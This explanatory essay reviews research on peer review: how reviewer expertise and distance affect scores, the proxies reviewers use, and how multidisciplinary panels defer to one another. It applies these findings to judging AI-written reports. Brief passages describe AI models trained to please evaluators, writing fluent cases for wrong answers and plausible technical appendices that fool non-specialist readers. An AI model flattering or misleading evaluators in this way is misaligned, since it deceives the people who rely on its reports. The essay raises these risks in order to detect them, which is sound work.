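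The studies differ on how the spread of scores relates to expertise. Gallo and colleagues found that scores varied more among the more expert reviewers. When two reviewers read one of the weaker applications, their scores differed by an average of 1.09 points if the pair had high expertise and 0.95 if it had low expertise. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers who agree that an application is poor may still give it quite different scores, and that experts rate more applications as poor. Expertise also explained only a few percent of the variation in scores, so it is a poor predictor of any particular reviewer's score.

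Evidence from the NIH seems to point the other way. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were biased in favour of projects in their own area, but also better informed about them. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), used 93,558 applications and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

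Good researchers attract more citations, so related applicants may also be better. To account for this, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation increase in quality.

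Li then separated bias from expertise. In simplified form, the equation is

D = α₀ + α₁Q + α₂R + α₃RQ

where D is the funding decision, Q is the quality of the application and R is how closely the committee is related to the applicant. A positive α₂ means that related applicants do better whatever their quality, which Li interprets as bias. A positive α₃ means that quality makes more difference to the decision when the applicant is related, which is a sign of expertise. Li found both.

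This requires measuring the quality of rejected applications too. Li used later citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. The large NIH grants in the study usually go to projects with substantial early results, so applicants often publish those results even if they don't get the grant. If established researchers attract citations regardless of merit, this method understates the bias.

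Closely linked reviewers' expertise seems to improve funding decisions slightly more than their bias harms them. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published paper, excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

### Why specialists are sometimes harsher and sometimes kinder

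Several differences between the studies could explain why related reviewers were kinder at the NIH. Reviewers knew the applicants' names both at the NIH and in the study by Gallo and colleagues, where they were harsher on work close to their own, so knowing the names can't by itself explain the difference between those two.

The measures also differ. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found the applicant's work useful, but one who studies the same topic may think poorly of it. NIH committees also discuss applications before the final vote, so a related member can persuade the others to support an applicant. Both differences probably matter, but a more recent study suggests they are not the full explanation.

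Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the reviewer's publications, a method much closer to that of Boudreau and colleagues than to Li's. Reviewers scored the proposals before any discussion. Yet experts gave slightly better scores than non-experts, averaging 2.85 against 3.01 on a five-step scale where lower is better.

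One difference that could explain the results of all four studies is whether reviewers help decide how money is divided over a longer period. The reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the permanent members at the NIH sit on standing committees for several years and see many competing applications. If they believe that their own field deserves more support, they can steer money towards it. Reviewers in the other two studies had less opportunity to do this. Gallo and colleagues' reviewers typically received one application at a time, and the evaluators in the medical school experiment scored a random set of 15 for a single competition. But this is only a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways and the foundation did not assign its reviewers at random.

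If this explanation is right, the findings do not contradict each other. Specialists see more flaws, which lowers their scores, but some also want their field to do well, which raises them. The result depends on which effect is larger. Paid evaluators of AI reports mostly lack the second motive, so the experiment, in which specialists gave lower scores, is probably the better guide to how specialists would score such reports.

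Franzoni and colleagues also followed the funded projects for at least five years and corrected for observing only those projects. Experts' scores predicted publications, citations and public attention, while non-experts' scores did not. Experts were generally accurate when they gave a poor score but made large errors when they gave a very good one. An expert's criticism therefore seems to deserve more trust than their praise, at least on a committee of this kind.

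### Averaging scores and combining criticisms

In an invented example, an interdisciplinary proposal has four flaws in each of its two fields. One specialist from each field reviews it, and each finds 75% of the flaws in their own field and 25% of those in the other. On average, each specialist finds three flaws in their own field and one in the other, and so misses four of the eight.

Suppose reviewers start from 10 and subtract half a point for each flaw they find. The two specialists each find four flaws, mostly different ones, so both give the proposal an 8. Their average is also 8, which reflects only four flaws, although together they found more.

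The funder learns more by combining the two lists of criticisms. If the specialists' chances of finding a flaw are independent, both of them miss it with a probability of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. The combined list therefore contains

8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.5 flaws

on average. Now take a proposal with eight flaws in a single field and send it to two specialists in that field. Each finds six, and their combined list contains 8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 7.5.

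| Proposal with eight flaws | Flaws behind the average score | Flaws on the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| Two fields, one specialist from each | 4 | 6.5 |
| One field, two of its own specialists | 6 | 7.5 |

The two proposals have the same number of flaws, but the interdisciplinary one looks better by either method. Combining the criticisms halves its advantage from two flaws to one. In practice the combined list may miss more flaws than this, because some belong to neither field. Neither specialist would list the false claim about ten days of warning in the hospital report if each checked only their own section.

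The example also shows how outsiders can be more lenient without being more erratic. If a specialist has a 75% chance of finding each of eight flaws, the variance of the number found is 8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.5. If an outsider has a 25% chance of finding each, the variance is also 8 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 1.5. The constant scatter in the experiment is therefore no evidence against the idea that outsiders miss flaws.

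Boudreau and colleagues doubt that adding more outsiders would solve the problem. They are clearly right if the outsiders' results are averaged. If each outsider finds 25% of the eight flaws in the one-field proposal, the average is two flaws, whether there are ten outsiders or a hundred. Combining their lists looks much more promising, since ten outsiders would together find about 7.5 of the eight flaws if each had an independent 25% chance of spotting each one. But outsiders often lack the same knowledge. If finding a flaw requires familiarity with a laboratory method that none of the ten has used, they will all miss it.

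### Where a penalty on interdisciplinary work could come from

Reviewers know less, on average, about interdisciplinary proposals than about others. If this only made them miss flaws, they would give interdisciplinary proposals higher scores. Gallo and colleagues point out that this prediction conflicts with reports that these proposals succeed less often, such as the Australian results. Something else must outweigh the effect of missed flaws, and there are at least four possible explanations.

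The simplest explanation for the penalty is that interdisciplinary proposals really are weaker. In the example, they would have to be a lot weaker. The two-field proposal needs more than twelve flaws to look worse than the one-field proposal with eight if the funder averages scores, though ten are enough if the funder combines criticisms. Real weakness is therefore a more plausible cause of the penalty where reviewers share their criticisms than where they only submit scores.

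Sharing may also have an effect of its own, because a reviewer who hears about a flaw in an unfamiliar field can't easily tell whether it is minor, and might overreact. Each specialist in the example learns of 2.5 new flaws from the other's list if the proposal is interdisciplinary, but only 1.5 if it is not. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments with 369 evaluators who saw other people's scores after giving their own. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones, but it made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators had similar expertise. This is some evidence against the idea that people overreact to criticism from other fields in particular, although these evaluators were responding to scores, which are less informative than a list of specific flaws.

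Reviewers may also object to things that are not flaws. A laboratory biologist might complain that a project has no control group when the economists on the team have a good way of doing without one. Each specialist in the example finds two fewer real flaws in the interdisciplinary proposal than in the other. If each also raises two mistaken objections to it, the interdisciplinary proposal loses its advantage, and a third puts it at a disadvantage. Such objections would be a form of cognitive particularism, a reviewer's tendency to favour the topics, methods and standards of their own field. The experiment would not have detected this tendency if outsiders raised fewer mistaken objections than the number of real flaws they missed.

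The last candidate is a penalty on novel ideas, which interdisciplinary projects often contain. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by checking whether each pair of a proposal's subject terms had already appeared in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 terms has 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs, and it counts as more novel the more of those pairs are new. Evaluators scored the most novel proposals 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, other things being equal. Most of this penalty came from the most novel fifth of the proposals. At the low end of the novelty scale, a little more novelty raised scores.

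This would be more than enough to outweigh the leniency of outsiders, but the estimate is much less reliable than the one for distance. Researchers can randomly assign a proposal to an evaluator, but they can't randomly make it more novel and leave everything else unchanged, so Boudreau and colleagues adjusted statistically for the proposal's topics, its length, its references and the author's record, among other things. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, a small number for so many adjustments.

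Without statistical controls, the penalty on novelty was just 0.25 points and could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that an unmeasured difference in quality is unlikely to explain the full penalty, because adding more controls generally made it larger. This is reasonable, but the estimate grows tenfold depending on the choice of controls, which calls for some caution. They also accept that highly novel ideas may have lower average returns, in which case the lower scores would not be a mistake.

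*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper about the same competition, described the penalty as a drop of about seven places out of 150 for each standard deviation of novelty. Doubts about whether novel projects were feasible could explain less than half of the penalty. The experiment did not measure how interdisciplinary the proposals were, so it can't show how much of this penalty falls on interdisciplinary work.

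The best supported of the four explanations seems to be that reviewers raise mistaken objections based on their own field. This would explain why papers with broad topics did worse at single-subject physics journals but not at interdisciplinary ones, and why Italian panels were hardest on multidisciplinary candidates with strong records. Real weakness explains neither pattern well. A dislike of novelty may well contribute, but if reviewers disliked it everywhere, broad papers should have done worse at the interdisciplinary journals too. A study that recorded each reviewer's criticisms and had specialists check which were valid could distinguish these explanations much better than another comparison of scores.

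### How far outside the outsiders were

All the evaluators were successful medical researchers, with 101 publications on average. Even those furthest from a proposal's topic knew how medical studies work and what a plausible result looks like. Boudreau and colleagues say the distances are probably more like those between subfields than between whole fields, and that they did not compare experts with lay people.

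It is unclear how evaluators even further from a proposal's field would score it. A lay person might be more lenient still, because they would notice even fewer flaws. But they might also fail to see why an idea is valuable, or mark it down because it is hard to follow. The steady rise in scores within medicine doesn't settle this, because even the most distant evaluators were medical researchers scoring medical proposals. The genomicist and the health economist who read the hospital report are probably further from each other's sections than most of these evaluators were from the proposals they scored, and a crowd worker with no scientific training is further from both sections.

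## What reviewers rely on when they cannot judge the content

When reviewers can't follow part of a work, they may judge its quality by features they can see, such as the author's name, the journal or the amount of mathematics. Researchers can measure how much one of these features affects scores by changing it and leaving the rest of the work alone. In such experiments, irrelevant technical content raised scores a little, mostly among people who did not know the technique, while a famous author's name raised them a lot.

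### Equations and brain scans

After moving from pure mathematics into social science, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether people in social science are too easily impressed by mathematics. In the study, 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees and some experience of reading research read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. For each participant, one of the abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract concerned sequential effects, and the equation's symbols had no meaning in either context.

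The extra sentence raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. Ratings rose by 6.6 points among the 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and by 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other areas such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, ratings fell by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Eriksson also reports no effect in medicine, but 16 participants are too few to tell whether there was one.

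Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the people impressed by the equation were probably closer to the subject, on the whole, than those who weren't. Knowing the subject seems to have helped less than knowing the kind of content Eriksson had added. Similarly, a health economist might give the hospital report credit for a page of genomic notation that a genomicist would recognise as padding. General experience did not help Eriksson's participants either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson cautions that the experiment did not test whether mathematical training itself makes the difference, and people who choose technical degrees may differ from others in many ways.

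In an earlier experiment, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad one just restated the finding. Some versions of both explanations included an irrelevant statement that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe. Such statements raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class. They did not raise those ratings among 48 neuroscience experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included the brain statements.

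*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) repeated the study online with 430 participants, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among participants with less expertise. In the fitted model, this effect disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience.

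However, the more expert participants were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small gap, and even some experienced academics gave high marks to explanations that explained nothing. Resisting a proxy and judging the content are therefore different skills. Someone choosing evaluators for AI reports would need to test both, for instance by adding irrelevant technical detail to some reports and real errors to others.

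Other surface features have had mixed effects. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up with 322 participants, people also found longer explanations more satisfying. But in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that adding a picture of a brain to an article barely changed its credibility. Combining their data with the original data gave an effect of 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments in which neuroscience had a mild overall effect on laypeople. Technical decoration seems to shift judgments slightly, which could matter when two reports are close in quality but would rarely make a plainly bad one convincing.

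### A famous name on the same paper

An author's name can have a much larger effect on reviewers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a real finance paper by two authors at the same American university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have influenced their decision to accept.

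| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These recommendations matter because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it sends back for revision after the first round. Smith's name also raised the ratings on narrower questions, such as whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions, even though the data were the same in every version. Reviewers therefore did not just add a bonus for reputation at the end. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression of someone spreads to judgments about their other qualities.

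Smith and Inoua both wrote this paper, so its quality can't depend on which of them the journal mentioned. At least one group of reviewers must have given the name too much weight, even if Nobel laureates write better papers on average, as a reviewer could argue in defense of using the name.

The experiment used only one paper, and reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it. A name probably has less influence on a paper that is clearly excellent or hopeless. Huber and colleagues also did not report how the effect varied with reviewers' knowledge of the topic, so their result shows that reviewers rely on reputation, but not that they rely on it more when they lack expertise. The evidence that they do comes from the experiments with equations and neuroscience.

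Among those who replied to the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who had received an anonymous invitation. This offset part of the penalty, and the remaining difference from fully anonymous review was not statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. Where journals show authors' names from the start, the bias may therefore be more an advantage for famous authors than a penalty for unknown ones.

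A university's name seems to be a weaker signal. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts, with the status of the author's country and university varied. It found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. The two results are compatible because the difference in status here was much smaller than between a Nobel laureate and a newcomer.

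Reputation may be especially hard to overrule in interdisciplinary work. One reviewer Vesma interviewed had assessed a paper that used social science methods in the physical sciences. The reviewer thought the paper's interviews and their analysis were poor and asked for major revisions, but suspected that the editors gave more weight to a co-author's prominence in the field than to the review. If this one reviewer's suspicion is right, the editors used a reputation earned in one field to settle a question about methods from another.

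### Prestige and team size at leading journals

The experiments isolate the effect of a proxy, but they provide little evidence of how much proxies matter in ordinary editorial work. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) examined 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. *Science* accepted 11.6% of manuscripts from the most prestigious fifth of institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious two fifths. It accepted 9.9% of papers with ten or more authors and 3.3% of those with five or fewer.

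These gaps don't show that editors were biased, because prestigious institutions and large teams have more money and equipment, which may well produce better papers. Zhang told the University of Vermont that differences in quality and sensitivity to status both likely contribute. The study has no measure of quality independent of the review process, so it can't determine how much each contributes.

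Editors at *Science* first decide which manuscripts deserve a full review, usually with quick advice from a board of outside experts, and send only about 17% to specialists for detailed review. After accounting for topic, team size and other characteristics, the advantage of the most prestigious institutions was about a third as large in the final decision as in the initial screening. One explanation is that people rely less on prestige when they have a specialist's close reading to go on.

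Zhang and colleagues note that the screening could also produce this pattern. If editors hold manuscripts from unknown institutions to a stricter standard, the ones that pass will be unusually good, as interdisciplinary papers that reach print are. The advantage of famous institutions would then appear to shrink even if reviewers also favoured prestige.

If the first explanation is right, lack of time can have the same effect as lack of knowledge. *Science* received more than 10,000 submissions in 2023, and its editors could not have studied each one closely. A developer that has to compare thousands of AI outputs is in a similar position, even if its staff know the subject well.

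Hiding authors' names is one remedy, but it can create a new proxy if authors choose whether to use it. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018) compares authors who let reviewers see their names with those who asked for anonymity. For the most prestigious institutions, editors sent 37.6% of the named papers to reviewers but only 14.2% of the anonymous ones. The gap could be because editors distrust authors who ask for anonymity, or because authors put their names on their best work. In the second case, an editor could learn something about a paper's quality from the choice alone.

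### Journal rankings and interdisciplinary departments

Assessors can also judge a paper by the journal that published it. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) tested this proxy by comparing three British centres for innovation studies, an interdisciplinary field, with three leading business schools. The comparison used a journal ranking drawn up by business school academics.

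They first had to establish which departments were more interdisciplinary. One of their measures, coherence, captures the links between fields that interdisciplinary distance leaves out. It compares how much distant fields within a department's publications actually cite one another with how much they would if citations simply followed the size of each field:

coherence = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ · dᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

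Here pᵢⱼ is the share of citations that go from field i to field j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the fields and pᵢ is the share of field i. Suppose a department is half economics and half engineering, and the distance between them is 0.8. The denominator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If half the citations cross between the fields, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the coherence is 1. If only 5% do, the coherence is 0.1. A developer could use the same idea to find AI reports whose sections rarely cite one another, although a citation between two sections does not prove that their claims fit together.

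The innovation centres were more interdisciplinary than the business schools but did worse on the journal ranking, apparently because the top journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower-ranked ones. Citations to the papers themselves did not support the business schools' lead, and Rafols and colleagues conclude that the ranking is biased against interdisciplinary work.

This comparison covers only six organisations, and it sets one proxy against another, since citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Rafols and colleagues say that conflicting indicators make conclusions about performance less certain. Still, the ranking could plausibly fail, because academics made it for business schools. A journal's rank may be a good guide to papers in that field but a much weaker guide to a paper that also draws on engineering or sociology.

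### When a proxy is informative

Reviewers can reasonably use a feature as a proxy for quality if it is more common among the good works in the group they are judging than among the bad ones, and if this remains true when authors know that reviewers look for it. The second condition usually requires the feature to be hard to fake. It is much harder to imitate a long record of careful experiments than to add a meaningless equation.

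Let s be the share of works that are sound, a the share of sound works with the feature, and b the share of flawed works with it. The probability that a work with the feature is sound is then

P = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

If a and b are equal, P equals s, and the reviewer learns nothing from the feature. The table applies the formula to an invented set of 100 sound and 100 flawed reports, where the feature is a detailed technical appendix.

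| | Sound reports with an appendix | Flawed reports with an appendix | Chance that a report with an appendix is sound | Chance that a report without one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix is informative | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Flawed reports imitate it | 80 | 70 | 53% | 40% |
| Many sound reports lack it | 30 | 20 | 60% | 47% |

In the top row, writing a convincing appendix takes an expert several weeks, and few authors of flawed reports manage it. A hospital that trusts every report with an appendix accepts 80 sound reports and 20 flawed ones. In the middle row, an AI model can write a plausible appendix in minutes. Under the same rule, the hospital now accepts 70 flawed reports, and an appendix is barely any evidence that a report is sound. The appendices may look the same as before, so a reader who can't judge their content can't notice the change.

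The bottom row resembles the problem with journal rankings. Nobody is faking anything, but many sound works lack the feature because they come from a field where it is uncommon. A funder that rejects everything without it would lose 70 of the 100 sound works. Interdisciplinary work is especially prone to this error because reviewers may have learned their proxies in a single field.

In management research, technical language may already have become a less reliable sign of quality. According to The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review, and editors say it's making science harder*, submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared. Many of the extra papers were full of jargon, and papers that relied more on AI tended to be worse written and were rejected more often. The jargon evidently did not fool the journal's reviewers, who were specialists, but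 Eriksson's results suggest that readers from other fields might be easier to impress.

To find out whether a proxy still works, specialists can check a random sample of works with the feature and another without it. In the example, checking even 20 reports from each group would probably show that the appendix had lost most of its value. They should repeat the check as models change, especially if developers train the models on the scores.

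### The evidence open to a non-expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a non-expert could use to decide which of several experts to believe: the quality of the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record. A reader of an AI report can ask how much of each kind the report provides.

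An AI report provides plenty of argument, and a non-expert may be able to find a contradiction in it, such as a hospital report's promise of ten days of warning from tests that take up to fourteen days to process. A contradiction like this is strong evidence against the report. But a smooth argument is only weak evidence for a report, because a consistent argument can start from a false premise, and AI models can write a fluent and confident case for a wrong answer.

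Agreement between AI answers is easy to get but hard to interpret. Suppose two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second adviser just repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. Two runs of the same model are probably closer to the second case, because they share the same training. A human specialist's agreement is stronger evidence, provided the specialist can judge the claim and reaches a view before seeing the model's answer.

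An AI report's closest equivalents to credentials are the developer's reputation and the model's results on standard tests. These may help a hospital choose between models, but they can't help it choose between two reports from the same model, because both have the same credentials. By the formula above, a feature that every report shares leaves the probability unchanged. Credentials are more useful for comparing human research papers, which usually have different authors.

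The interests behind an AI output are less obvious than those behind a grant application, where the applicant wants the money. The model's developer wants customers, and developers often train models to produce answers that evaluators rate highly, so an answer may please readers for reasons other than being right. Disclosing who paid for a report, as many journals require of authors, would not show whether this had happened. To check, a hospital could ask for the report twice, once hinting that it wants to buy the monitoring programme and once hinting that it doesn't, and see whether the recommendation changes.

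Track record could be a better guide to the work of AI models than to that of human authors. A researcher may publish only a few papers a year, and their reputation partly reflects how earlier reviewers treated them. Huber and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who observed that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, so a famous author's record can partly result from their fame. A model can answer thousands of questions with known answers, and a checker can mark them without knowing which model wrote them.

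It is hard to find questions similar enough to the one at hand. A model that is excellent at separate questions about genomics and health economics may still combine the two badly. The hospital could test it on past decisions about monitoring programmes whose results came out after the model's training ended, and have specialists from all the relevant fields check its conclusions together. If the model got 18 of 20 such cases right, its true success rate could plausibly lie between about 68% and 99%. Even if the hospital knew the rate precisely, it would not know whether the report it was evaluating was one of the failures.

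## How multidisciplinary panels reach decisions

When reviewers on a grant panel don't know a subject, another member may, so they don't have to judge by names and technical style. They then have to decide how far to trust that member. Panel members mostly defer, adopting the judgment of whoever they think knows the subject better. This spares them from guessing about unfamiliar fields, but it makes their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right.

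### The rules that panel members report

*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) examines 12 panels in five American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. It draws on 81 interviews, 66 with panel members and the rest with panel chairs and the funders' staff. Nearly all the proposals borrowed from other disciplines, but each had a home discipline.

Panel members described three rules. The first was to judge a proposal by the standards of its own discipline, so one member would not fault a political scientist for writing in a rigid, scientific style. The second was to defer to the expert. One historian wanted to contest a colleague's low opinion of a proposal about Russia, but gave way when the colleague said there were already eleven books on the topic in Russian. The third was to accept that different disciplines use different methods. One member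 annoyed another by asking every applicant for a hypothesis, including those whose research didn't call for one.

According to Lamont and colleagues, panel members treated doubts about an expert's judgment as a breach of these rules, and such breaches were the most frequent source of conflict.

Panel members wanted interdisciplinary proposals to balance breadth and depth. A specialist on China first wanted experts to confirm that a proposal met the needs of its own discipline, and only then asked whether it offered anything to others. Members disliked proposals that borrowed fashionable theories without mastering them. The complaint is reasonable, but often only someone from the field a theory came from can tell whether an applicant has mastered it. The specialist's test also gives little guidance when a proposal belongs equally to two disciplines. An art historian on one panel said that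 students who combine art history with anthropology may satisfy neither field.

### How non-specialists decide whom to trust

The historian in the Russian example could not check the eleven books, but members in this position can observe whether a specialist seems to have something to gain. Many members said they were hardest on proposals from their own field, which fits the medical grant competition, where closer experts gave lower scores. This harshness made specialists look impartial. One chair said that adding Middle East specialists to a panel reduced the number of Middle East proposals that got through.

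Members built trust in other ways. Some volunteered that they knew an applicant's supervisor. One calculated his own average scores, found that he had marked anthropology and history lower than other subjects, and told the panel. Members who openly promoted their own field lost credibility. But impartiality was easier for some than for others. A historian called harshness towards history a luxury, since history proposals did well anyway. Colleagues described two philosophers, whose field wins few awards, as very eager to see it represented.

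These signs help a panel detect self-interest, but they are poor evidence of accuracy. An impartial specialist can still be wrong, and harsh criticism may come from narrow standards as easily as from high ones. Members also relied on personal taste when they lacked expertise. One supported a proposal on dance because she loved dance, and another favoured a project on songbirds after a trip to watch them. Their colleagues could accept this because neither had anything to gain, but a fondness for songbirds is not evidence that a research plan is good.

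Every panel member Lamont and colleagues interviewed believed the panel had found the most deserving proposals. The study explains why they believed this, but it has no data on what the winners or losers later achieved, so it can't show whether they were right.

### What panels do to individual judgments

Kristin Oxley, of the Research Council of Norway, watched panels at work as well as using interviews, which reveal only what people remember and are willing to say. *Partial and particularistic* (Oxley, 2025) found that individual assessments of interdisciplinary proposals were partial and tended towards cognitive particularism, which means favouring the reviewer's own field. *Hvordan jobber fageksperter med vurdering av søknader* (Oxley, Schjølberg and Strøm, 2026), a presentation of this research to Norwegian research administrators, draws on 81 panels and 94 interviews. It reports that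 reviewers mainly assess the parts of a proposal that match their own expertise and give little credit for the potential of the rest.

This can be true even though the American panel members said they were hardest on their own field. An economist may be tough on economics proposals because she sees their flaws, and also mark down a history proposal because it lacks the kind of evidence economists expect. The American panels had a rule against marking proposals down for that second reason, but the complaint about the member who always wanted a hypothesis shows that people sometimes broke it.

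One reviewer in the presentation knew only half of a project's subject matter, hesitated to give it the top mark, and gave it a middling score. Scoring this way could put good interdisciplinary proposals at a serious disadvantage. In an invented example, reviewers score from 1 to 7, and a funder supports every proposal that averages 6 or more. Each reviewer correctly scores the half they know, gives the other half a 4, and reports the average. A proposal that deserves a 7 on both halves would then get 5.5 and miss out on funding.

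| True quality | Score for a single-field proposal | Score for a two-field proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The average score is 4 in both columns, but the best single-field proposal wins funding and the equally good two-field proposal doesn't. The middling marks raise the weak two-field proposals' scores, but not enough for them to win. Interdisciplinary proposals could therefore succeed less often even though outsiders are no harsher on average.

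If this habit is common, scores from people outside the field should vary less than those from specialists. The evidence leans that way. Scores varied more among Gallo and colleagues' more expert reviewers, although the medical school experiment found no clear difference. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger set of reviews from four Norwegian funders and found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their subject expertise. The researchers had predicted the opposite. However, experts might disagree more because they notice different things.

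Oxley (2025), in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, finds that a panel may reinforce middling marks, although it could correct them by listening to a member who knows the part of the proposal that other reviewers don't. One interviewee said that reviewers would often tell the panel to disregard their mark for a proposal outside their area, but that the easiest course was still to take some sort of average of all the marks. Another mechanism is group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Oxley reports that discussion tended to strengthen reviewers' focus on faults and their avoidance of risk. Low success rates made the focus on faults worse, because reviewers came to see their task as finding reasons to reject.

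In one case from the presentation, a social science panel discussed a COVID-19 proposal that its members had scored from 4 to 6. One member had given it all 4s, mainly because it seemed unreasonable for a social science panel to fund a subject with so much money available elsewhere. A member who had given it all 6s then said that it read more like a science project and that the scores should reflect this. This may have been a fair judgment about which panel should handle the proposal, but it did not address whether the research was good.

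Discussion can also improve reviews. In *Meetings that matter*, Oxley (2025) finds that reviewers who expect a discussion work through proposals more carefully because they want to protect their reputations. One interviewee described waking at four in the morning before a meeting to go through all the grades and notes again. The meeting also lets members pool what they know and correct mistakes. In another panel, a reviewer realised during the discussion that a score of 4 rested on a misunderstanding and offered to raise it to 6.

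Oxley adds that these benefits depend on the task. Reviewers who are not responsible for presenting a proposal may read it quickly and mostly ask whether they like the idea. One panel, short of time, lowered an interdisciplinary proposal to a 4 because its members found it messy and hard to understand, then joked about how fast they had been. They didn't check whether the proposal was muddled or whether a specialist in the missing field could have explained it.

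Oxley's two findings are compatible. Discussion can correct an error that someone on the panel can recognise, but if nobody knows the relevant field, careful reading and a long meeting may only make the panel more confident. Her studies are exploratory, so they are better evidence that these things happen than of how often they happen.

*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line, but that can change a large share of the winners. If 100 proposals compete for 20 grants and 12 proposals cross the line, six lose a grant they would have won and six others gain one, so discussion has replaced 30% of the winners. The estimates don't measure whether the new winners are better.

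### Deference on two Australian panels

Australian researchers set up two seven-person panels, one in basic science and one in public health, to test a simpler review procedure. For *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’* (2017), Coveney, Herbert and colleagues interviewed all 14 members and two observers about these panels and others they had served on. For each proposal, one member acted as spokesperson and opened the discussion by summarising its strengths and weaknesses.

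The spokesperson had a lot of influence. One member called it "a bit of a myth" that six or seven reviewers give independent scores, since they defer to the spokesperson's greater knowledge. Another said that a proposal had almost no chance if its spokesperson was lukewarm. A third said that panels usually discarded outside reviews that contradicted the spokesperson. Similar deference occurs outside Australia. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) reports that NIH panel members anchor their scores to those announced by the few reviewers who examined the application in detail.

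Deferring to a spokesperson makes sense if that person knows the subject, but one public health member said they were not an expert in any of their six assigned proposals. Members thought such mismatches were less likely on the national medical research council's regular panels, which match people to proposals more carefully. On those panels, however, the best-qualified person often had to leave the room under strict conflict-of-interest rules, and the remaining members then had to follow someone who knew less.

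Claims to expertise could also be hard to resist. A member of the basic science panel liked one proposal, but a colleague who disliked it repeatedly claimed to be an expert in the area. The member felt they had no real choice but to give that opinion more weight. The public health panel seems to have handled this better. Its members also deferred on unfamiliar topics, but they considered the spokesperson's view instead of accepting it automatically.

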